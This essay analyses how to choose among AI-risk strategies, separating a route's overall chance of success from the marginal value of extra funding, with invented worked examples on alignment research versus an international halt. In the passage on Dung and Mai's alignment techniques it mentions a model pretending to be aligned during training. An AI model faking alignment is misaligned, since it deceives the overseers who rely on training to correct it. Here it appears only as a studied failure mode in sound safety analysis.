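# Chance of success versus value of extra effort in choosing AI risk strategies

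## Two questions about an AI risk strategy

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that would outperform people at nearly every intellectual task. Many experts fear that building one too soon could end in catastrophe. A small field of researchers, campaigners and donors is trying to lower the risk, but they disagree about how. Some want to make advanced AI safe while companies keep developing it, and others want governments to slow or stop development. Choosing between these strategies raises two questions. Which one is most likely to succeed? And where would extra effort most increase the chance of a good outcome? The answers can differ, sometimes by a lot, and people can easily answer one question and act as if they had answered both.

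*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, lists these dangers from AI: human extinction caused by a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended), instability between states, and misuse by malicious people. Misalignment causes the most disagreement over strategy, because people's views differ widely on how hard it is to avoid.

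### The alignment route and the prevention route

The alignment route is the attempt to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue what people intend while development continues. Most of it is technical research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey that sorts about 800 links to work in the field, describes its subject as technical work meant to keep future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects.

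The prevention route means trying to slow, cap or halt the development of superintelligence by law, treaty or agreement. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement that would halt dangerous advances in AI capability but let people keep the safe applications they already have. It would last until development could go ahead without the risks. So prevention can be temporary, though some of its supporters would like it to be permanent.

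The physicist Max Tegmark (2025), in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, divided the field into people who want to race to superintelligence safely and people who don't want to race to it at all. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* (2025), a reply, calls that framing counterproductive and describes two plans instead. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination, then put humanity in a better position to build aligned superintelligence later. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race can't be stopped. These are roughly the prevention and alignment routes.

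According to the post, people who think superintelligence will probably be a catastrophe if it comes out of anything like the current race are more likely to work on Plan 1, while those who think a little safety effort will probably be enough, or will at least be easier than a strong international slowdown, are more likely to work on Plan 2. A commenter under Tegmark's post described the same split in stronger terms, with one group working on safe superintelligence because stopping the race seems "nearly impossible" and another working on stopping the race because building superintelligence safely during one seems "nearly impossible".

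That plausibly describes how people choose, but as a method of choosing, it only tells them which plan they expect to work. A person can be right that Plan 2 has the better odds and still be wrong to join it, if it already has so many people and so much money that adding a little more would change almost nothing. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* makes this argument later. Its author, a self-described alignment pessimist, thinks Plan 2 gets so much more money than Plan 1 that funding Plan 1 looks more useful even for people who place more hope in Plan 2. One commenter wrote that the choice "should depend on neglectedness more than credence", meaning more on how little effort a plan already gets than on how much one believes in it. The commenter's example ran in the opposite direction from the post's: if nobody were making even a little safety effort, more of it would be worthwhile even for someone who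 expects disaster.

The post gives no funding figures, though, and a small budget doesn't by itself make an extra dollar valuable. A plan may have little money because nobody has found anything useful to spend it on. To compare the plans, a donor needs some measure of what an extra dollar would achieve in each.

### Overall chance, marginal effect and average effect

Let x be the total effort that goes into a route, in dollars or years of work, and let P(x) be the route's overall chance of success given that much effort.

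The marginal effect is the change in the probability of a good outcome from one more unit of effort. On a graph of the strategy's chance of success, P, against effort, x, it is the slope of the curve, dP/dx, as long as the extra successes come in cases where no other route would have worked.

The average effect is the chance of success divided by total effort, P(x)/x. On the same graph, it is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the point the route has reached. Dividing the marginal effect by the average effect gives the route's elasticity, which is the percentage change in its chance of success from one per cent more effort. If the curve starts at zero and flattens as it rises, because people do the most useful work first, the line from the origin is steeper than the curve at that point, so the average effect overstates the effect of the next unit of effort.

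This example compares two invented routes. Route A will probably work and has received a lot of funding, while Route B will probably fail and has received much less. A "point" is one percentage point of probability, and the marginal figures include only increases in the chance of a good outcome.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall chance of success | 60% | 5% |
| Total spending | $3 billion | $400 million |
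| Average effect per $10 million | 0.2 points | 0.125 points |
| Marginal effect of the next $10 million | 0.01 points | 0.1 points |

Route A has a 60% chance of working, twelve times that of Route B. But a donor with $10 million to give should give it to B, where it would make a good outcome more likely by one chance in 1,000, compared with one in 10,000 for A. The 60% isn't a reason to give to A, because A has that chance even without the donation.

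The marginal figures hold only for sums that are small compared with the total. If a donor gave $5 billion to route B, the hundredth $10 million might well achieve less than the first.

A donor's $10 million raises x by $10 million only if nobody else responds by spending less. Simon Skade argued in September 2026 that AI companies do spend less on some kinds of safety work when others fund it. The companies have commercial reasons to pay for research that protects their brands and keeps them out of court, and they will fund it until another dollar spent on it earns them no more than another dollar spent on making AI more capable. An outsider who funds the same research mostly saves them the expense, so the size of a gift can overstate how much it adds to x, even when the slope of the curve is right. Skade doesn't extend this argument to more ambitious alignment work or to policy advocacy,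 which companies have little reason to fund.

### Three meanings of "the chance that a plan works"

People who argue about the odds of a treaty, or of alignment research, are often quoting different probabilities under one name.

Sometimes they mean the chance that the plan works if people carry it out in full. For example, someone might think a halt to superintelligence has a 50% chance of leading to a good outcome if the major powers sign it, check each other's compliance and enforce the terms. At other times they mean the chance that people carry out the plan and it works. If the same person thinks there is a 10% chance of governments going through with the halt, this chance is 10% of 50%, or 5%. This is the overall chance of success, P(x), and the value for route B in the table.

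A single plan can look excellent by one measure and poor by the other. In a 2026 interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that the current path won't allow that time. His group's slowdown proposal, *AI 2040*, is explicitly a recommendation and not a prediction. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* makes the same distinction, telling sceptics that a plan that is extremely unlikely to work could still be good if it did. It asks opponents of an international halt whether a halt would be worse than what happens without one, which is a separate question from whether a halt will ever happen.

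Splitting the overall chance this way also shows where extra effort could help. Lobbying that raises the chance of adoption from 10% to 10.2% adds 0.1 percentage points to the halt's overall chance, because an adopted halt has a 50% chance of success. Research on verifying compliance that raises the chance of success after adoption from 50% to 51% adds the same amount. The lobbyist and the researcher might therefore be equally useful even if they disagree about which number is the plan's "real" chance.

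The remaining meaning is the chance of a good outcome by any route. With A at 60% and B at 5%, that chance is between 60% and 65%, depending on how likely both are to succeed. People usually give this number when asked how likely AI is to go well, but on its own it is little help in deciding where to work. Two people who both put it at 20% may hold opposite views of alignment and treaties. Even if they agree on every route's chance, they can disagree about which of those chances extra effort would raise.

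### Dividing by the headcount

The average effect is easy to calculate, so people may use it in place of the marginal one. In 2022 Jordan Taylor, a doctoral student, posted a table on the Effective Altruism Forum that estimated the expected value of a career in AI safety. For scenarios in which safety work plausibly matters, Taylor gave the alignment research community a 10% chance of averting a disaster that would otherwise happen, then divided that by the expected number of people in the field to estimate one researcher's impact.

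A commenter objected that this is an average and that the marginal impact should be lower. The commenter wrote that the community's chance of averting disaster with 500 people seems like a lot more than half its chance with 1,000.

Suppose 1,000 researchers have a 10% chance of success, and 500 would have had an 8% chance. The average contribution is 0.01 percentage points per person, but the first 500 people add 0.016 points each and the second 500 add only 0.004. A newcomer joins after all of them and, if returns keep diminishing, adds less than 0.004 points.

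Taylor used the average because newcomers don't yet know how good they will be at research. A few people probably do most of the important work, so the mean contribution is a better guess than the median researcher's. This accounts for differences in talent but not for order of arrival, since a newcomer of exactly average ability still finds that other people have taken many of the best problems.

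Taylor accepted the point and added a correction to the spreadsheet. The correction assumes that each further researcher adds less than the one before, along an exponentially decaying curve. The rate of decay is set by estimating the chance of success if the field were half its size. With the invented figures above, where half the field keeps 80% of the chance, the next researcher adds about 0.0018 points, less than a fifth of the average. The commenter preferred to assume that each doubling of the field's cumulative work removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk. Using headcount as a proxy for cumulative work, the next researcher then adds about 0.0029 points. The choice of curve changes the answer by a factor of about one and a half, but both answers are far below the average of 0.01.

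How large the correction really is depends on a number nobody has. The commenter thought that if another doubling removed 5 to 10% of the risk, Taylor's results might come out only a bit smaller. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, adopted the doubling method for a field of roughly 1,100 people, took 5% as the default, and said plainly that no one has measured it. (Hazem has since acknowledged errors in the post's forecasts, and now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.)

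Another participant in the 2022 exchange found the correction nitpicky and doubted that anyone could write down a believable curve. Returns might even increase for a while, since one brilliant researcher may have no hope of solving alignment alone, while a whole organisation might manage it. Where returns increase, the next person can add more than the average. This is a fair objection to assuming that the curve always flattens, but the headcount method would still be wrong, only in the other direction.

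An average also can't show that extra work does harm, because P(x)/x is never negative, while a marginal effect can be. In a comment on Hazem's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent alignment pessimist, argued that the hard part of working on AI is making one's impact positive rather than negative, since even worthless research uses up attention. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, believed that much past safety research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. If they are right about some line of work, dividing the field's total chance of success by its headcount would still give a small positive figure for each new recruit to that work.

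This mistake matters most when someone is comparing routes. The overall chance of success is the numerator of the average effect, so ranking routes by average effect still favors those likely to succeed, even though the ranking looks like a measure of cost-effectiveness. In the table above, route A has a higher average effect than route B (0.2 points versus 0.125). A donor who relied on those figures would give the $10 million to A and lose nine-tenths of the good the money could have done.

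## How the chances of several routes combine

If a grant raises one route's chance of success by one percentage point, the chance of a good outcome may rise by less, because some of the new successes may come in cases where another route would have worked anyway or where something else essential is missing. The table in the previous section avoids this problem because it includes only increases in the chance of a good outcome. But funders usually start with a guess about one route, and to estimate how much a grant improves the chance of a good outcome, they need to assume something about how the routes combine.

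### When one route is enough

Take routes A and B again, with a 60% and a 5% chance of success. Assume that either would be enough by itself, and that they are independent, so that learning whether one has worked tells you nothing about the other. The outcome is then bad only if both fail:

P = 1 − (1 − pA)(1 − pB) = 1 − 0.40 × 0.95 = 62%

Raising A from 60% to 61% adds 0.95 percentage points to P, while raising B from 5% to 6% adds only 0.40. One route's success changes the outcome only if the other fails, and B fails in 95% of cases while A fails in 40%.

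Redundancy alone therefore favours the likelier route, so B is the better use of money only if a dollar spent on it adds more than about 2.4 times as many points as a dollar spent on A. If the earlier table's marginal figures (0.01 points for A and 0.1 for B) had been gains in each route's own chance, overlap would have reduced them to 0.0095 and 0.04. B would still have been the better use of money, but by about four to one instead of ten to one.

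Some of A's advantage comes from measuring progress in percentage points. A point on A removes one-fortieth of its chance of failure, but a point on B removes only one ninety-fifth of B's. Equal proportional cuts have equal effects. Halving A's chance of failure, from 40% to 20%, or B's, from 95% to 47.5%, lowers the chance that both fail from 38% to 19%. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Defense in depth* makes the same argument about layers of protection against a threat. So if a year of work removed the same share of each route's remaining chance of failure, redundancy would favour neither route. That seems a lot to assume here, since halving B's chance of failure means raising its chance of success from 5% to 52.5%.

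*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) applies this structure to extinction risks in general. Humanity can prevent a catastrophe, respond before it becomes global, or be resilient enough for some people to survive and recover. Extinction happens only if all three defences fail. Cotton-Barratt et al. conclude that it is usually best to split the budget between the three. This doesn't follow from the multiplication alone, because the best split also depends on how much it costs to strengthen each defence.

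### When the outcome needs both

Now suppose a good outcome requires A and B together. A might be the discovery of a reliable alignment method, for example, and B its use by every company that builds the most advanced systems. Then

P = pA × pB = 0.60 × 0.05 = 3%

One more percentage point on B now adds 0.60 points to the overall chance of success, while one more on A adds 0.05. Extra effort therefore helps more on B, the weaker of the two, unless a point on A takes less than a twelfth of the effort of a point on B.

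Economists would call the routes substitutes if either is enough and complements if the outcome needs both. If A's chance rose from 60% to 80%, an extra percentage point on B would add less to the overall chance if the routes are substitutes (0.20 points instead of 0.40), but more if they are complements (0.80 instead of 0.60). Good news about alignment could therefore be a reason to leave prevention work if the two are substitutes, or to join it if they are complements.

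### Birnbaum's importance measure

Engineers use these same slopes to decide which part of a machine to improve. Rausand, in *Component Importance*, a set of lecture slides on reliability, credits the idea to Z. W. Birnbaum, who proposed it in 1969. Birnbaum's measure is the partial derivative of the system's reliability with respect to the reliability of one part, holding the other parts constant:

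importance of part i = ∂P/∂pᵢ

It also equals the system's reliability when part i is certain to work, minus its reliability when part i is certain to fail. For route B, that is 100% − 60% = 40% when one route is enough, and 60% − 0% = 60% when the outcome needs both. This difference is also the probability that part i is critical, meaning that, given the state of the other parts, the system works if part i works and fails if part i fails.

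Rausand points out that a part's importance doesn't depend on its own reliability. When choosing between AI strategies, this means that B's 5% chance of success affects the value of adding a percentage point to A's chance, but not the value of adding one to B's.

*Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (Szajowski and Średnicka, 2021) analyzes a machine whose three parts have reliabilities of 95%, 99% and 96%. If the machine needs all three, the 95% part has the highest importance score, 0.9504, and the 99% part has the lowest, 0.912. If any one part is enough, the order reverses, with the 99% part scoring 0.002 and the 95% part 0.0004. The first set of scores barely differs because every part is already good, so the case for fixing the weakest part first is strong only when that part is much weaker than the rest.

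To get from importance to the effect of money, multiply by how fast money raises the route's own chance:

dP/dx = (∂P/∂pB) × (dpB/dx)

Here x is spending on B. The first factor depends on the other routes, and the second depends on B's own prospects for improvement. Either factor can make a route look like a poor investment.

### Routes that fail together

All of this assumed that the routes succeed or fail independently. Rausand warns that the derivative definition doesn't work when parts can fail from a common cause, as AI safety measures often can.

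Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, start with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the failures always coincide, the chance is still 10%, and nine of the ten techniques add no protection.

They then compared seven real alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, relying more on argument than on experiment. Three of the techniques train a model on feedback or examples from people, from another AI or from a weaker supervisor. All three are easy to add to the way companies already build models, and they have nearly the same weaknesses. For instance, all three can fail if a model pretends to be aligned during training, or if judging an answer isn't much easier than producing one.

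In AI debate, two systems argue before a human judge. Representation engineering edits a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. These techniques have mostly different weaknesses, and Dung and Mai think that together they could cover almost every failure condition on their list, if they are compatible. But neither protects against a model that generalises dangerously from its training to new situations, a problem that threatens six of the seven techniques. Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour a technique with unusual weaknesses over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as existing methods.

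Whole routes can share a weakness too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that superintelligence arrives too soon for either A or B to work. Otherwise A works 75% of the time and B 6.25%, independently. The routes' overall chances are still 60% and 5%, and the chance of a good outcome drops only from 62% to 61.25%. But raising B's overall chance by one point now adds 0.25 points to the chance of a good outcome instead of 0.40, because B can succeed only when there is enough time, and A then fails only 25% of the time. Cutting the chance of an early arrival from 20% to 19% would add 0.77 points, about three times as much.

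Correlation might also favour B. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that an AI emergency could spur governments to halt development, provided humanity survives it. Such an emergency seems most likely where alignment is going badly. If prevention succeeded only in cases where alignment failed, the chance of a good outcome would be 65%, and each further percentage point of prevention in those cases would add a full point to that chance. Prevention would add nothing if it succeeded only where alignment would have succeeded anyway.

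I know of no measurement that says where in this range the real figure lies.

Competition between companies and countries probably lowers the combined chance of success, since racing leaves less time for alignment research and is unlikely to make a treaty easier to negotiate.

### What extra years are worth

A temporary halt fits neither formula exactly, because on its own it only postpones superintelligence. Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks. They think it might take decades to do the research needed to end a halt safely. The value of those extra years is how much they raise alignment's chance of success.

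As an invented example, suppose that chance is rT/(rT + 10), where T is the number of years before superintelligence arrives and r is the pace of alignment research, with r = 1 for today's pace. In this example, superintelligence arrives in 5 years without a halt and in 15 years with one.

| Pace of research (r) | Chance with 5 years | Chance with 15 years | Gain from the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
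| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 0.5 | 20% | 43% | 23 points |
| 1 | 33% | 60% | 27 points |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 10 | 83% | 94% | 10 points |

Ten more years achieve nothing if nobody does alignment research, and little if the research is so fast that it would probably succeed anyway. On this curve, slightly faster research makes an extra year more valuable when alignment's chance of success is below 50%, and less valuable when it is above 50%. The turning point would be different on another curve. Someone pessimistic about alignment would therefore see delay and alignment research as complements, while an optimist would see them as substitutes.

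More time can also improve the chance of success at many stages at once. A commenter under *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, a 2026 post, imagined a chain of AI systems in which each one aligns a more capable successor. The chance of success at each stage depends on how much more capable the successor is and how much time is spent aligning it, and the plan works only if every stage succeeds. Ten stages with a 95% chance each give a 60% chance overall. If more time raised the chance at each stage to 98%, the overall chance would be 82%.

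Governments may never agree to a halt, of course. Let h be the chance that they do, s the chance of a good outcome with a halt, and u the chance without one:

P = h × s + (1 − h) × u

With a 10% chance of a halt and the curve's figures for today's pace, P is 36%. Raising h by one percentage point adds s − u, or about 0.27 points, to P. Raising u by one point adds 0.90, and raising s by one point adds 0.10. A one-point gain from alignment work that helps within five years therefore raises P nine times as much as a one-point gain from work that helps only during a long halt, although plenty of research would presumably help in both cases.

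The two earlier formulas are special cases of this one. Someone who thinks a good outcome is impossible without a halt sets u to zero, so P = h × s and the outcome requires both the halt and the research. Someone who thinks a halt would be enough, perhaps because it would be permanent, sets s to 100%, and then either route is enough. Supporters of a global shutdown and of a controlled slowdown disagree about h and s as well. The formula also assumes that campaigning for a halt does not change u, which is false if the two routes damage each other.

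### Four scenarios and their conditions

Barnett and Scher describe four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and eventually use them. In the US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and dominate its rivals. In Light-Touch, private companies stay in charge with little government interference. In Threat of Sabotage, great powers hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to wreck them.

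| Scenario | Main conditions for success | Rated risk of losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries agree, enforce the halt for as long as necessary, and make later development safe | Low |
| US National Project | The US avoids seven kinds of failure, including war and misalignment | High |
| Light-Touch | Alignment is fairly easy, and defences keep up with new weapons | High |
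| Threat of Sabotage | Rivals can see and disrupt dangerous projects in time | Medium |

The National Project must avoid all seven failures to reach its goals, so its chances of avoiding each one multiply. Barnett and Scher give no probabilities, but if the project had an independent 80% chance of avoiding each failure, it would have a 21% chance of avoiding them all. If its chance of avoiding misalignment were only 20% and the others stayed at 80%, the overall chance would be 5%. Raising the chance of avoiding misalignment by one percentage point would then add 0.26 points to the overall chance, while the same increase for any other failure would add only 0.07.

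Light-Touch could succeed in three ways: one actor gains decisive power and controls AI development, defensive technology keeps everyone safe, or countries reach a verified agreement. People could pursue all three at once, but Barnett and Scher argue that all three depend on alignment being relatively easy and on defences holding up against rogue actors. If they are right, the three routes would tend to fail together, so having all three adds less robustness than it first appears to.

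Threat of Sabotage requires security at AI projects to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see what is going on and interfere. Better security could therefore make the strategy less likely to succeed, whereas Birnbaum's measure normally applies to systems where improving a part never makes the whole worse.

The world will follow one of the four scenarios, or some mixture, though one can turn into another. They therefore aren't separate attempts that can back each other up, and the overall chance of a good outcome is the average of the chances in each scenario, weighted by how likely the scenario is. If a scenario has a 30% chance of happening, raising its chance of ending well by one percentage point raises the overall chance by 0.30 points. Work that helps in several scenarios raises the overall chance through each of them. Preventing the theft of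 AI models, for example, would help both a halt and a National Project.

Barnett and Scher give a similar reason for focusing on a halt. They consider both how likely each scenario is and how far work in it would reduce the risk, and they expect work on the other scenarios to reduce it little. Their argument is about marginal effect, so it doesn't require a halt to be likely. They say a global halt isn't politically tractable at present.

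Within the halt scenario, they call winning over decision makers the most difficult hurdle. In the earlier example, a halt has a 10% chance of adoption and a 50% chance of success once adopted. With those figures, adding one percentage point to the chance of adoption raises the overall chance of success five times as much as adding one point to the chance of success after adoption through better enforcement. Yet much of their agenda concerns enforcement, such as ways to monitor AI chips. That could still be sensible if the same effort by researchers would add more than five times as many points to the second chance as to the first, or if governments are more willing to sign an agreement they know how to enforce.

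### Counting conditions

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* criticizes most safety plans for being "depth-first", meaning that every step has to work. Its main example is Google's plan from April 2025, which it still considers the best from any leading AI company. It lists eight conditions for that plan, including no sudden jumps in AI capability, tests that reveal dangerous abilities, and Google's willingness to devote enough computing power to alignment research. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight would hold would be only 43%.

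A breadth-first plan would combine several actions that rely on different conditions, so that one can work when the others fail. Three such actions, each with an independent 50% chance, would give an 87.5% chance that at least one works. If all three turned out to depend on the same fact, that chance would be only 50%.

One commenter liked the idea of combining low-effort measures that are individually unlikely to work, such as adding stories about well-behaved AI to training data. Ten independent measures with a 2% chance each would have an 18% chance of at least one working. Raising one measure's chance by a percentage point would add 0.83 points to the total, because the other nine would usually all fail. Redundancy is a serious objection to a new measure only when something else is already likely to work.

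The post also recommends finding and focusing on the paths to success that depend on the fewest conditions. On the post's reading, Barnett and Scher imply that a halt is such a path, though the post notes that they don't put it that way. According to a footnote, the joint probability of all the conditions is what matters, and having few conditions is only a rough sign that this probability is high.

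The number of conditions can be a very rough sign of a plan's chance of success. A plan with two conditions, at 90% and 5%, has a 4.5% chance, while the plan with eight conditions at 90% each has about a 43% chance. The count also depends on how finely someone divides the conditions, which doesn't affect the probability. "Governments agree to a halt" can be counted as one condition or as four: the United States agrees, China agrees, other countries join, and later governments keep their word.

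The number of conditions is a slightly better guide to marginal effect. Adding a point to the two-condition plan's weak condition raises that plan's chance by 0.90 points, because only one other condition can fail and cancel the gain. Adding a point to any condition of the eight-condition plan raises its chance by 0.48 points, because seven others can fail. But the count doesn't reflect how much each point costs. Ignoring any overlap between the plans, if $1 million buys one point on a condition in the longer plan, the shorter plan is the better buy only if the same money buys more than about half a point on its weak condition.

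## Neglectedness, diminishing returns and elasticity

The cost of raising a route's chance of success by one percentage point is very hard to observe, because nobody can run a treaty campaign, for example, a hundred times on different budgets and count the successes. People therefore estimate it from things that are easier to guess, mainly how much funding the route already has and how much difference a given percentage increase in that funding would make.

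### The three-factor formula

The best-known method started as a rule of thumb. Holden Karnofsky (2013), in *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, described how the charity evaluator GiveWell was looking for causes to recommend to large donors. He wanted causes with unusually little philanthropic funding relative to their importance, their tractability and the opportunities they offered. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the factors formal definitions in late 2014, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* (the initials stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness):

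importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved

tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources

neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

When you multiply the three factors, the percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar.

A route to surviving superintelligence may either work or fail, with no partial success, so "percentage solved" has to be reinterpreted. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which adapts the formula for people choosing careers, scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction in it. Under that convention, solving 1% of the problem is equivalent to raising the probability of solving all of it by one percentage point.

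The formula can be applied to the two invented routes in the report's first table. Route A had a 60% chance of success and $3 billion, and route B had a 5% chance and $400 million.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability: points gained per 1% more funding | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Neglectedness: increase in funding from $10 million | 0.33% | 2.5% |
| Points gained from $10 million | 0.01 | 0.1 |

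Importance is the same for both strategies, since a point of probability is worth the same whichever one it comes from. B's tractability is only a third higher than A's, so most of B's tenfold advantage comes from having less money. The calculation doesn't use the 60% or the 5%.

*Strategic Cause Selection* describes how Coefficient Giving, the funder that grew out of Karnofsky's project, uses the factors today. The funder puts much more weight on importance than it did a decade ago and somewhat less on tractability, which it has found hard to judge a few years ahead. It prefers neglected causes but doesn't insist on them. Its examples of what other funders neglect include promising work with a low chance of success, so on its account a low chance can be one reason a route is short of money.

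### Points per doubling or elasticity

People often assume that doubling a route's funding has about the same effect however much it already has. This assumption has two interpretations, which treat the overall chance of success very differently.

On one reading, each doubling adds a fixed number of percentage points. If that number is 5, going from $10 million to $20 million adds 5 points, and so does going from $1 billion to $2 billion. The curve is logarithmic:

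P = a + b ln x, so dP/dx = b/x

Here x is total effort, and each doubling of x adds b × ln 2, or about 0.69b. The slope depends on b and the amount of money, but not on P.

The other reading is that elasticity is fixed. One per cent more effort then raises the chance of success by e per cent of its current value:

P = c × xᵉ, so dP/dx = e × P/x

At a given elasticity, a low P counts against a route. If the elasticity is 0.3, one per cent more effort adds 0.12 percentage points to a 40% chance of success, but only 0.006 percentage points to a 2% chance.

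*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) points out that the three factors work with either measure of progress, provided that importance and tractability use the same one. If tractability is an elasticity, importance has to be the value of raising P by one per cent of itself. That is an increase of 0.4 percentage points for a route at 40% and 0.02 percentage points for a route at 2%. Multiplying an elasticity by the full value of success leaves out P, which overrates the 2% route by a factor of 20 relative to the 40% route.

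The better reading depends on why the chance of success is low. Suppose a treaty campaign has a 2% chance. If the chance is low because governments would probably break any treaty they signed, getting more signatures helps only in the few cases where the treaty would hold, which fits a fixed elasticity. If it is low because hardly anyone has campaigned yet, the 2% doesn't imply that doubling the campaign would achieve little, so points per doubling fit better.

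80,000 Hours instead asks what share of the *remaining* problem a doubling of effort would solve. If the answer is 10% for every route, a high chance of success counts against a route, because doubling the effort adds 8 percentage points to a route with a 20% chance of success but only 1 point to a route with a 90% chance.

### A worked comparison

Give the two routes new figures and use elasticities. A has a 40% chance of success, $1 billion in total spending and an elasticity of 0.05. B has a 2% chance, $20 million and an elasticity of 0.3. Another $1 million adds

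A: 0.05 × 40 ÷ 1,000 = 0.002 points

B: 0.3 × 2 ÷ 20 = 0.03 points

The same small amount of extra money raises B's chance of success 15 times as much as A's. B has 6 times A's elasticity and a fiftieth of its money, which together would give B a 300-fold advantage, but B's chance of success is only a twentieth of A's. If either route would be enough by itself and the two are independent, B's advantage falls to about 9 times, because both might succeed.

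These are the values at which the two routes would tie (before any overlap), changing one input at a time:

| Input | In the example | At a tie |
|---|---|---|
| B's elasticity | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| B's chance of success | 2% | 0.13% |
| B's total spending | $20 million | $300 million |
| A's elasticity | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| A's total spending | $1 billion | $67 million |
| A's chance of success | 40% | No tie possible |

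Even if A's chance of success were close to 100%, B would still gain about six times as much per dollar, as long as A's elasticity stayed at 0.05. But a mistake about B's elasticity or spending could make A the better choice.

Smaller mistakes can also put A ahead if they coincide. If B's elasticity is really 0.12, its chance 0.8% and its spending $50 million, each input is wrong by a factor of two and a half, and A comes out slightly ahead. Someone who likes B could easily make all three mistakes in its favor. 80,000 Hours says it is reasonably confident in a comparison only when the scores differ by a factor of 100 or more. It treats differences below about 30 as close calls, which would include B's lead of 15.

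The elasticities matter most and are the hardest inputs to check. B's advantage would be 2.5 if A and B had the same elasticity, but 50 if they gained the same number of points per doubling.

The choice of curve also affects how much money B could absorb. Both curves can pass through B's current position with the same slope, which gives the first extra dollar the same value, so a small donor can ignore the difference between them. A large foundation can't, because the curves differ on when B's next dollar stops being worth more than A's. On the logarithmic curve, this happens once B has $300 million and a 3.6% chance of success. With a fixed elasticity, it happens at about $960 million and 6.4%.

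### Why returns might be logarithmic

Cotton-Barratt bases the argument for the logarithmic curve on our ignorance of how much spending a problem requires. Suppose a problem is solved only when total spending reaches some amount D, and nobody knows D to within a factor of ten. D might then be about as likely to lie between $10 million and $20 million as between $1 billion and $2 billion. If so, each doubling of spending has the same chance of reaching D. The true curve is a single step, but the expected curve is smooth because it averages over the places where the step might be.

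Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, uses this to put a number on tractability. Let z be the amount people have already spent without success, and let p be the probability that they succeed by the time the total reaches some much larger amount y. Then

chance of success from the next dollar = p ÷ (z × ln(y/z))

Multiplying by B, the benefit of a solution, gives the three factors again. B is the importance, 1/z is the neglectedness, and p ÷ ln(y/z) is the tractability. Cotton-Barratt hadn't set out to reproduce them and took the match as some evidence that the framework is sound. It is fairly weak evidence, because the 1/z term comes from the assumption about D.

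Tractability depends on the logarithm of difficulty, so a bad guess about difficulty has a much smaller effect on the tractability estimate. Someone who expects an even chance of success within a hundred times the current effort should expect the next doubling to add about 7.5 percentage points. If an even chance would take a million times the current effort, the next doubling should add about 2.5 points. A 10,000-fold difference in estimated difficulty therefore changes tractability by a factor of three.

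In this formula, p is the route's chance of success with vastly more effort than it is likely to get, not its overall chance of success. A route might have a 2% overall chance because it has little money, and still have a p of 50%. Another might have the same 2% chance but a p of only 4%, because its supporters doubt that any amount of money would be enough. For the same y and z, the first route is about 12 times as tractable. A low overall chance is therefore evidence against extra effort when it reflects doubt that the route can work at all.

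For most research, Cotton-Barratt takes B to be the benefit of having a solution a year sooner, since someone would probably find it eventually. Breaking a code to read one urgent message is an exception, because a late solution is worthless. Alignment research looks more like codebreaking if a misaligned superintelligence would be irreversible. An extra dollar then matters only if it brings a solution that would otherwise have missed the deadline, so x should be all the effort expected by then, not just the effort so far. If a field has spent $100 million but will have spent $2 billion by the deadline, dividing by the smaller figure overstates the value of the next dollar by a factor of 20.

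Cotton-Barratt has a separate argument for research fields that contain many problems, as they usually do. Suppose the problems range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, with a similar number of problems in each, and that hard ones are worth no more on average than easy ones. If people solve the easy ones first, each tenfold increase in difficulty yields about the same total benefit for ten times the work, so the field's total benefit grows roughly logarithmically with the work done.

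The result holds fairly well even when people don't know which problems are easy. Suppose a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, and researchers split their effort evenly among all those still unsolved. As total effort rises from 200 units to 1,000, the return on extra work falls to about a quarter of its earlier level, compared with a fifth under a logarithmic curve. But the argument doesn't apply to fields where one discovery matters far more than the rest, and alignment might be such a field.

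Cotton-Barratt also found some real cases that fit logarithmic returns. Nicholas Rescher, a philosopher of science, observed in 1978 that the number of first-rate discoveries grew steadily while the resources for science grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. New drug approvals in the United States have followed a similar pattern, though other causes may contribute. An essay for the OECD reports broad agreement that steady percentage gains in areas such as corn yields and the number of transistors on a chip have required more and more research. This supports diminishing returns, but not logarithmic returns in particular.

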